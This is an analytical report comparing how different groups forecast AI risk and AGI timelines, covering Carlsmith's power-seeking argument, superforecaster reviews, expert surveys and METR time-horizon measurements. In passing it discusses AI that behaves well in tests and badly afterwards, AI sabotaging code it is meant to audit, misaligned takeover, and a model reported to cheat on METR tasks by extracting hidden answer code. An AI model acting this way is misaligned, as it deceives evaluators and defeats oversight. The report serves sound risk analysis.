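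This formula applies easily to misuse of AI. The threat still comes from a person or a state, and the new question is how much AI adds to their capability. The formula is harder to apply when the threat comes from the AI system the defenders are running.

The first difficulty is judging intent. An analyst can judge a foreign government's intent from its speeches, its record and its intercepted messages. An AI system's goals emerge from training, and its developers have no reliable way to read them. Its record is also weak evidence of its goals. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists among the preconditions for disaster that some AI systems will be able to tell whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

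The formula also treats threat and vulnerability as separate quantities, which is reasonable when the attacker is an outsider. But if a company uses one AI model both to write its software and to check that software for sabotage, a flaw in the model's goals makes an attack more likely and harder to detect. Suppose there is an even chance that the model is sound. If it is sound, an attack has a 1% chance of happening and a 10% chance of succeeding. If it is flawed, the figures are 50% and 90%. The overall chance of a successful attack is then about 23%, but multiplying the average threat (25.5%) by the average vulnerability (50%) gives only 13%.

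Security officers already deal with a similar threat from insiders, employees who have legitimate access and turn against their employer. They usually give each person the least access the job requires, make two people approve any dangerous action, and keep logs that employees cannot alter. These precautions carry over to AI systems fairly well, though less so once the organisation depends on an AI system to read the logs of its own actions.

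Gradual handover doesn't fit the formula. Nobody intends it, so multiplying by intent gives a risk of zero. For earthquakes and equipment failures, engineers replace the threat term with the frequency of past events, but no society has yet handed its decisions to machines, so there is no frequency to use.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Another approach is to list, in order, everything that would have to happen and estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) does this for misaligned takeover by 2070. The argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand the world well enough to see what power would gain them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

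In 2023 Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, hired the forecasting company Good Judgment to check the estimates. Good Judgment's superforecasters reviewed the argument and gave their own probabilities under a contract that Open Philanthropy reports was worth $231,000.

| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
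| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do about $1 trillion of damage or more | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
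| Catastrophe: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability stated | About 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They thought powerful AI was more likely to arrive, companies would have stronger reasons to deploy it, and making it safe would be harder. Multiplied together, their answers to the first four premises give a 10% chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes will do a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith's answers give 14%, so the two sides nearly agree.

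Almost all of the gap comes from the estimates of what would follow that damage. Carlsmith's figures imply a 38% chance that it would lead to existential catastrophe (0.40 for disempowerment × 0.95 for catastrophe), and the superforecasters' imply 2% (0.05 × 0.40). The disagreement about disempowerment accounts for more of the gap. If the superforecasters had accepted Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment and changed nothing else, their overall estimate would have risen from 0.2% to 1.7%. Accepting only the 95% for catastrophe would have raised it to 0.5%.

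The catastrophe premise is partly a judgment about values. Someone who thinks people could live well under AI rule may accept that humanity would lose power for good and still not call that an existential catastrophe. Some attendees at the Summit on Existential Security also separated the two, so this distinction does not neatly divide superforecasters from safety specialists.

The disagreement about disempowerment is over whether people would bring AI systems under control after the systems did, for example, a trillion dollars of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some LEAP forecasters expected warning events to lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who also reviewed Carlsmith's argument, doubted that people would respond adequately to a warning. He also thought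 that only a narrow range of AI systems would be capable enough to do great damage and still weak enough to stop.

The national security survey gives little support to the superforecasters' view. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about the biggest gaps in defences against AI threats, 59% of respondents chose the speed of response, 48% legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% coordination between government and companies. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Slow governments may still act after a disaster, as they have before, so these answers are a reason to put the probability of disempowerment above 5%, but not necessarily near 40%.

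Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' estimates. Carlsmith found their written arguments unpersuasive, considered their record less proven on long-term questions, and had already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower.

### Does multiplying many steps understate the risk?

Critics of Carlsmith's method argue that anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, an error they call the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year.

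Part of the problem is that people find it hard to assume that the earlier steps have happened when estimating a later one. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start, so the estimate for the fifth should be above 50%. Similarly, if misaligned AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, AI is probably unusually powerful or governments are unusually careless, and both make disempowerment more likely. People also hesitate to give answers near 100%. If someone who believes that each of six premises is 95% likely writes 85% every time, the product falls from 74% to 38%.

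Soares reduced the argument to three premises and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Most of the difference from Carlsmith's 5% comes from Soares's beliefs about AI, but a shorter argument also has fewer premises whose uncertainty can lower the total.

Multiplying the probabilities gives an exact result, however many steps there are, if each probability correctly assumes the steps before it. To see whether the format was distorting the estimates, Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises and again got about 5%, but admits that this is a weak check for someone already used to thinking in six premises. Hedging can also inflate the product. If a forecaster privately puts disempowerment at 1% but reports 5% because it sounds more reasonable, the product is five times too high.

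The superforecasters' own answers are better evidence, and they suggest that the format did lower the result. Their stated overall probability was 1%, five times the product of their answers on the six premises. Aggregation explains some of this gap, because forecasters who gave a high figure for one premise probably gave high figures for others, and multiplying group averages loses that pattern. But they also answered a simpler question with no list of premises. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it came by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these make 2.4%, about 12 times the product of the six premises. The extra 130 years must account for some of the increase, but nobody can say how much. Even so, 2.4% is only half of Carlsmith's original figure and a small fraction of Soares's. The format may have lowered the superforecasters'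 estimate several-fold, but it cannot explain why they are so much less worried than Soares.

Carlsmith's 5% is also uncertain. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on mood. By May 2022 it had risen above 10%. The argument covers only misaligned power-seeking, and adding the chance that AI helps the wrong people gain power would raise the total.

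### What each group ranks first

Few forecasters have broken their estimates down as Carlsmith did, but surveys of national security professionals, LEAP's forecasters and AI safety leaders all asked which dangers mattered most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how an MIT team also asked 272 experts about this, in three rounds in late 2025.

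| Group | Question | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| National security professionals, 2026 | Top three AI threats to US national security | Adversarial misuse 72%; automated disinformation 51%; security weaknesses in AI systems 39%; humans gradually ceding agency to AI 39% |
| LEAP forecasters, 2026 | Likeliest cause of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | Errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, then military systems |
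| AI safety leaders at the Summit, 2026 | Which risks need more or less effort, from −2 to +2 | Takeover by people using AI, +0.78; misaligned AI takeover, −0.14 |
| MIT expert panel, 2025 | Up to three risks of most concern over five years | Weapons and cyberattacks 27%; concentration of power 24%; disinformation, surveillance and influence 22% |

The national security professionals ranked misuse by a human enemy first, as their work would lead one to expect. The question encouraged this answer by asking about threats to the United States. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also showed everyone the options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top. Still, the 39% for ceding agency is substantial, and it helps explain how a group that ranks misuse first could also give loss of control a high probability.

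Their answers changed when the questions were closer to their own work. Asked about AI in the military, 62% ranked AI speeding up decisions beyond what human commanders can follow among their top three concerns. In an optional section on nuclear weapons, answered by 42 people, 62% chose mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations as a top-three risk, and 62% chose automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment. They feared an accidental launch more than a deliberate one. In these scenarios, people can lose control of events without anyone attacking or the AI having goals of its own. A survey that offered only "misuse" and "misaligned AI" as options would miss these scenarios.

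The LEAP forecasters ranked deliberate weaponisation by people lower, in a second tier with transport accidents. This doesn't necessarily contradict the national security professionals, because LEAP's question was about a small event. A software error that shuts down a hospital network could kill 50 people, while a biological attack might kill far more but be much less likely. Someone could reasonably consider infrastructure errors the most likely cause of a small disaster and misuse the greatest threat to a country.

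AI safety leaders are the group most associated with fears of misaligned AI, yet 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to take over, for example by creating a permanent authoritarian state. They leaned slightly against adding effort on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. The question was about where additional effort should go, so someone who considers misaligned AI the greatest danger could still answer this way if they believe it already receives most of the field's attention. The lean came almost entirely from respondents who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more effort.

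The memos attendees read may also have influenced the result. A critic pointed out that several widely read memos at the meeting had argued for treating takeover by people as a priority concern. An organiser agreed that some had, but thought many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them.

Other groups share the worry about concentrated power. It ranked second among the MIT panel's concerns, and LEAP's experts gave roughly a 25% chance that two more of the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. National security professionals may be less likely to see this danger because the state they serve could be its source. One Summit attendee expected security agencies to handle AI-enabled bioterrorism and wanted the safety field to focus instead on authoritarian rule, which the attendee thought those agencies were more likely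 to cause.

### The MIT panel on AI pursuing its own goals

Of the four studies, only the MIT study quantifies the risk from misaligned AI alongside many other dangers. For each of 24 risks, Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. The experts did this once assuming that nobody takes extra precautions and once assuming that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

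| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | No extra precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The panel's list of the five most severe risks left out AI pursuing its own goals, although the panel gave it a higher chance of catastrophe than false information (12.8%), which made the list. The list ranked risks by average severity, and the experts apparently expected false information to do steady, moderate harm and misaligned AI to do either little harm or a great deal. This affects comparisons between groups, because people who rank dangers by typical harm will put misaligned AI lower than people who rank them by the worst case.

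The 9% and 17% are not comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, because the MIT study used a broader definition of the risk. It covered any AI system that acts against the goals of its designers or users, and $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic, so a malfunctioning trading program that caused a financial crash might qualify.

The MIT panel looks pessimistic even for events of that size. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together these imply about a 15% chance of an AI event of that size by 2031, whatever its cause. The MIT panel gave about the same chance to misaligned AI alone, and at least 10% to each of 18 risks. It also counted harm to democracy and privacy, which LEAP did not, but that can hardly explain all of the difference.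 Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts were not trained forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues.

The panel's results are available only in aggregate, and a breakdown by field would have meant little because some groups were so small. Of the panelists who named an employer, nearly half worked at universities, but only 12 worked in government and nine at leading AI companies.

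A more serious problem is that the experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise. Of the 272, 125 claimed expertise in AI pursuing its own goals and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. Ratings of different risks therefore come from partly different people, which may explain some of the differences between rows of the table. If people who study misaligned AI are more worried about it than others, as the selection problem among safety researchers suggests, then 9% is too high as an estimate of what the whole panel thinks.

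The question about top concerns avoids this, since all the experts saw all 24 risks. It also shows how little they agreed. If they had picked three risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen any given risk, and only 27% chose the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks. Some experts wrote that current AI systems have no goals of their own and only reflect the values people put into them. Others expected AI to be capable of long, sophisticated attacks on infrastructure by 2030. Field described the same disagreement over whether AI is a tool or an agent, and it persists in this panel, which includes more kinds of expert.

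### Bioweapons and distance from the laboratory

A forecaster's distance from the laboratory could help explain the differences between fields, if people who work with a technology every day fear it less than people who watch it from a distance. Mauro quotes Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who was surprised by how much respondents to the national security survey agreed about AI and biological weapons. Hopkins saw less agreement in conversations with people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience.

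Hopkins misstated the figures behind the remark, saying that 70% of respondents thought AI already raised the risk of bioweapons development and that 33% expected it to within two to three years. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 33% thought AI already raised the risk and another 37% expected it to within two to three years, for a total of 70%. Only 25 people answered this part of the survey, so 33% is about eight people.

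The comparison with biologists rests on Hopkins's impression of conversations, not on a sample. That impression may be accurate, but nobody asked the biologists the survey's question. The respondents were mostly specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some may have worked in laboratories. Hopkins also described how much the respondents agreed, which is different from how worried they were, since a group could agree completely that AI adds a little to a small risk.

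Laboratory workers are plausibly more doubtful because they know how hard it is to grow a pathogen, keep it alive and spread it, and a computer design removes none of those difficulties. But several security respondents made the same argument. They accepted that AI can already design pathogens and said the real obstacles are production and release. Others answered that today's limits are weak evidence of what AI will be able to do soon. The disagreement Hopkins noticed between the two professions therefore also exists within the security field.

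The security formula offers another explanation, which does not require either group to be wrong. Biologists are well placed to judge capability, meaning what a person with a given AI system and laboratory could make. Security specialists know more about intent and about which groups have tried to obtain such weapons. If each profession answers from what it knows, biologists will think of failed experiments and security specialists will think of determined attackers, so they will give different answers about the same risk.

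Distance from the laboratory does not explain the differences over AI itself in any simple way. The safety researchers who run experiments on misbehaving models are the most worried group, while the machine-learning researchers who build models are much less worried, though both work in laboratories. A useful test would be to ask biologists, builders of biological AI models and security officials the same question about bioweapons, and record how many years of laboratory work each person had done. If concern fell steadily with those years within each profession as well as between professions, laboratory experience would explain the differences better than the professions' different habits of thought.

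## Timelines: when each group expects human-level AI

In surveys taken in 2026, the median forecast date for human-level AI ranged from 2032 among national security professionals to 2050 among experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel. The groups answered different questions, and the group with the earliest date is not the one most afraid of extinction.

| Group and survey date | What has to happen | Median year |
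|---|---|---|
| National security professionals, April–July 2026 | AI has human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| The same respondents | AI significantly surpasses humans in all domains (superintelligence) | 2038; 20 people said never |
| AI safety leaders at the Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | Machines could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
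| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Machine-learning authors, 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Machine-learning authors, 2023 | Every occupation can be fully automated | 2116 |

The LEAP dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. If it happens, the experts put a 25% chance on its happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the experts' unconditional median date is nearer 2057 than 2050. This is approximate, since it combines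 the medians of separate answers. Superforecasters also gave 80%, so their unconditional median date is also later than their conditional one, 2047.

The security survey also reports an 80% figure, but it measures something different. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that 80% of respondents gave a best guess for AGI of 2035 or earlier. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, but 20 people said it would never follow AGI. If that figure leaves them out, the median for the whole group is later.

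### What counts as human-level

LEAP's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that beat nearly every lawyer and programmer but fell short of the best psychotherapists would not qualify. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists, so a forecaster who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it is really AGI, should answer 2045.

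The security survey's definition mentions no occupations, cost or judge. One respondent might think that an AI with expert knowledge of every academic subject qualifies, while another might require that it be able to run a company. The first respondent could reasonably give a date many years before LEAP's while still agreeing with the LEAP panel about everything AI will be able to do.

The best evidence that wording can produce gaps of this size comes from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, which asked some machine-learning researchers about tasks and others about occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could also fill every occupation, and the two dates should be close. But the median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this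 69-year difference as a framing effect. A gap of 15 or 18 years between groups that answered different questions is therefore weak evidence that they disagree.

The safety leaders' early date is harder to explain by definitions. Their question included physical jobs such as construction and hairdressing, and several attendees noted that this pushed their answers later, one of them by one to three years. It also required machines to be cheaper than people, while LEAP allows them to cost five times as much. LEAP's question is harder in other ways, since it covers every non-physical occupation and needs the panel's agreement, while the Summit's required only that automation be feasible. The safety leaders still gave 2033, 14 years before LEAP's superforecasters. Much of that gap is probably real disagreement about the pace of progress. Selection may have produced some of the disagreement, because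 people who think AGI is far off have less reason to work on AI safety.

### Do the security professionals agree with professional forecasters?

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' timelines "sit close to the professional forecasting community's predictions". Neither of the two sources they cite for those predictions is a panel of superforecasters. One is the model built by the AI Futures Project, a small research group that studies how fast AI will develop. The group's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

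The other source is a question on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, about the first "weakly general" AI system, a lower bar than human-level intelligence in all domains. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), a personal research page, put the Metaculus median in February at 2028 for weakly general AI and 2033 for general AI. The security respondents' 2032 is close to the 2033 median, which comes from a question the survey did not cite.

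LEAP's superforecasters are better described as professional forecasters, and their median is 15 years later than the security group's. The security group's median of 2032 also falls before 2039, the year by which LEAP's experts saw a one-in-four chance of AGI. So the claim holds for the AI enthusiasts among forecasters but fails for the forecasters with the strongest records, unless different definitions explain the whole 15-year gap. Nobody has asked both groups the same question.

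### Eight-hour software tasks

One of LEAP's questions avoids most of these problems because an outside organisation, METR, measures the answer. METR times how long human experts take to finish a set of software tasks and records which of those tasks an AI model can do. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. LEAP asked when a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

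The superforecasters were the most bullish group on this question, as they were on AGI, but in METR's 2025 survey about accelerating progress, the experts had been more bullish. Both groups placed AGI about two decades after the eight-hour milestone, so they evidently think that doing a day's programming is far from outperforming good professionals in every office job.

Their dates for the milestone already look late. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours for the record at the end of 2026, and was only slightly below the experts' 3.4 hours and the superforecasters'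 3.5.

The increase from 25 minutes to 186 is almost three doublings, or about one every three months. Reaching eight hours takes another 1.4 doublings, and at the same pace that would have happened in about September 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the long-run rate from 2019 to 2025 at slightly less than two doublings a year, at which eight hours would come in early 2027.

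The experts' own answers also imply very different rates of progress. The time horizon would have to double about every seven months to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December. If it then took until 2030 to reach eight hours, it would be doubling less than once every two years. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

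METR's measure has become harder to interpret since the spring. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the 50% time horizon, which is much longer than the 80% one, would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way.

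An independent analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. Individual horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the May record, that gives a range of about 1.3 to 7.1 hours, still short of eight. Another independent analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so growth within that range can look more impressive than it is. Almost all of the growth from 25 minutes to three hours was above that range.

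METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, describes capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". The superforecasters' forecast that a model would pass eight hours on METR's tasks in 2028 will probably prove too late, and the experts' forecast of 2030 even more so. But those tasks may stop being a reliable test before anyone can say exactly when a model passed eight hours.

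### How far each group has moved

The best evidence of how forecasts have changed comes from one long-range question that LEAP has asked twice. Panellists divided their probability among ten levels of impact that AI might have by 2040, on a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" like credit cards, Level 8 is a "technology of the century" like electricity, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

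| Average expected level, 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which halved the gap between them. But 74% of all participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level. The averages rose because slightly more people moved up than down, without a broad shift across the panel.

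This question covers AI's impact, so it does not show how much the panel's AGI dates changed. The safety leaders and security professionals also have no earlier date for comparison, although several security respondents wrote that their timelines had shortened in recent months. Machine-learning authors shifted their task-based date 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but their latest published forecast is now three years old.

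Members of the AI Futures Project, who update their forecasts every quarter, have shifted them further than any surveyed group. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member's median for AI that could replace a leading company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

A larger shift followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, after all the surveys in the table had closed. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times also plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

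All of the AI Futures Project's forecasters now think an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, the most bullish of them gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's report on how far AI can automate AI research, but not this conclusion. People with later dates can accept all of METR's findings and keep their dates, because they mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to a system that matches experts in everything. That step may require data from fields where data is slow to collect. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gives some support to this view.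 The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. LEAP's definition requires far more than meeting that standard, so panellists could reasonably react less strongly to METR's report than the AI Futures Project did.

### The scenario question that was not a probability

On average, forecasters expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid-progress scenario as "best matching" the state of AI by 2030, and 28% to choose the slow scenario. Murphy and colleagues first reported the 23%, incorrectly, as the chance of rapid progress by 2030.

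An expected vote share is different from a chance of winning. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think that candidate is 90% likely to win. Similarly, two panellists could both answer 23% when asked what share of their colleagues will choose "rapid", but for different reasons. One is sure that 23% will choose it whatever happens. The other thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose it, and that otherwise nobody will. Only the second thinks there is any chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid".

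Readers raised this in November 2025. They also pointed out that the results omitted the words "best matching", so they seemed to give the chance that a scenario would come true in full. One critic added that even the slow scenario was close to AGI, so someone who expected progress to stall had no natural answer. The Institute replied that panellists understood "best matching" to include outcomes slower than the slow scenario, and that other questions covered the extremes better. It accepted the other criticisms and rewrote the result as a forecast of what panellists would say.

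The AGI question of spring 2026 also relies on panellists' opinions, but it avoids this error. The 80% is the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, which either happens or doesn't, so it is a real probability. But it is about the panel's judgment, and could be wrong about AGI if the panel is slow to recognise it.

### Do earlier dates explain higher risk estimates?

Among the 59 safety leaders at the Summit, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give slightly higher probabilities of extinction or permanent disempowerment. This would be expected, because earlier AGI leaves people less time to learn how to control it. The correlation between AGI dates and risk estimates was −0.25, so dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With a sample this small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to zero.

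The correlation is weak partly because of who was asked. The attendees' dates for AGI ran only from 2027 to 2045, while the risk question ran to 2100. Nearly all of them therefore assumed that AGI would arrive decades before 2100, and they could differ mainly about what would happen afterward. A group that included people who expect AGI after 2100 would probably show a stronger correlation.

Doubt about whether AGI will arrive this century cannot explain much of the gap between the groups either. If LEAP's experts were certain that AGI would come before 2100, instead of 80% sure, and expected the same danger from it, their risk estimates for the century would rise by at most a quarter, while the gaps between groups are several-fold. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk was still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed AGI by 2070.

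The security professionals are the clearest counterexample. They expect AGI by 2032, a year earlier than the safety leaders do, yet most of them put the chance of AI causing extinction within 50 years below 1%. The safety leaders' median for extinction or disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. The two questions covered different outcomes and periods, and the security group's definition of AGI is looser, but a group that expected superintelligence by 2038 and thought it as dangerous as the safety leaders do would not have given such low estimates.

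Timing still matters within one person's forecast. LEAP's experts thought AI was five times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was rapid as if it was slow. Paul Christiano gave no number in September, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that by November he expected very rapid progress and thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months.

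These findings are compatible. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2030 and puts the risk at 5%, but would say 3% if it came in 2045. Another expects AGI in 2045 and puts the risk at 40%, but would say 60% if it came in 2030. Both think earlier AGI is more dangerous, yet the one who expects it earlier gives the lower risk, because the other thinks AGI is much more dangerous on either date. Asking each safety leader for a risk estimate under several assumed dates would show how much of their worry depends on timing, which the correlation of −0.25 does not show.

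## Bias: whether a forecaster's field predicts errors

The dates forecast for AGI haven't arrived, but the outcomes of many shorter-term AI forecasts are known, so it is now possible to check whether forecasters in any field consistently err in one direction. If superforecasters put a risk at 1% and AI experts put it at 10%, at least one group is wrong, but their disagreement alone doesn't show which.

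Someone who says that a field is biased about loss of control is making three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- The field's forecasts differ from other fields' forecasts. This requires good samples of each field answering the same question at about the same time.
- The field's errors lean one way. This requires known outcomes for many questions, unrelated enough that one surprise cannot decide them all.
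- The lean carries over to loss of control. Since there is no outcome to score, this requires an indirect link, such as a finding that people who made a certain kind of error on settled questions also give unusually high or low estimates of the danger.

### Superforecasters and experts on 38 settled questions

The 2022 tournament provides the best evidence of errors by field, because superforecasters and subject experts answered the same questions in the same months. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own subjects. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Educated members of the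 public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

The groups had similar totals but made large errors on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to each of four AI results that occurred, and the Brier score for each forecast.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
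|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

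On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 and the experts scored (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835, where lower is better. The experts did better by 0.12, but both groups did far worse than a forecast of 50%, which always scores 0.25. If AI had missed the gold standard, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.0074, a difference of only 0.007.

The experts' forecast scores better on average if AI's true chance of gold was above about 5.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. A single gold medal is evidence that it was, but events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen.

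One way to measure the strength of the evidence is to compare the probabilities each group gave the results. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the superforecasters' probability (8.6 ÷ 2.3), so it favours the experts' view of AI by 3.7 to 1. The ratios for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. If the four results were unrelated, multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour.

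But the results are closely related. All four depended largely on whether developers could keep improving large language models, and a forecaster who underestimated that in 2022 was likely to be wrong about all of them. In the extreme case, where the four results are really one event, the evidence favours the experts by a ratio of only 2:1 to 4:1. Under a standard formula, n linked questions are worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between the errors. Four questions with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent questions. The scoring is good evidence that superforecasters misjudged language models in 2022, but weak evidence that they misjudge AI in general.

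The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts had expected more technological progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made their errors smaller on AI, which advanced faster than both groups expected, and larger on climate technology, which advanced more slowly. The superforecasters also overestimated progress in climate technology, so their errors on AI don't come from a general tendency to underestimate change.

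### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates

The tournament also allows a partial test of whether forecasters' short-run errors are related to their beliefs about distant disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

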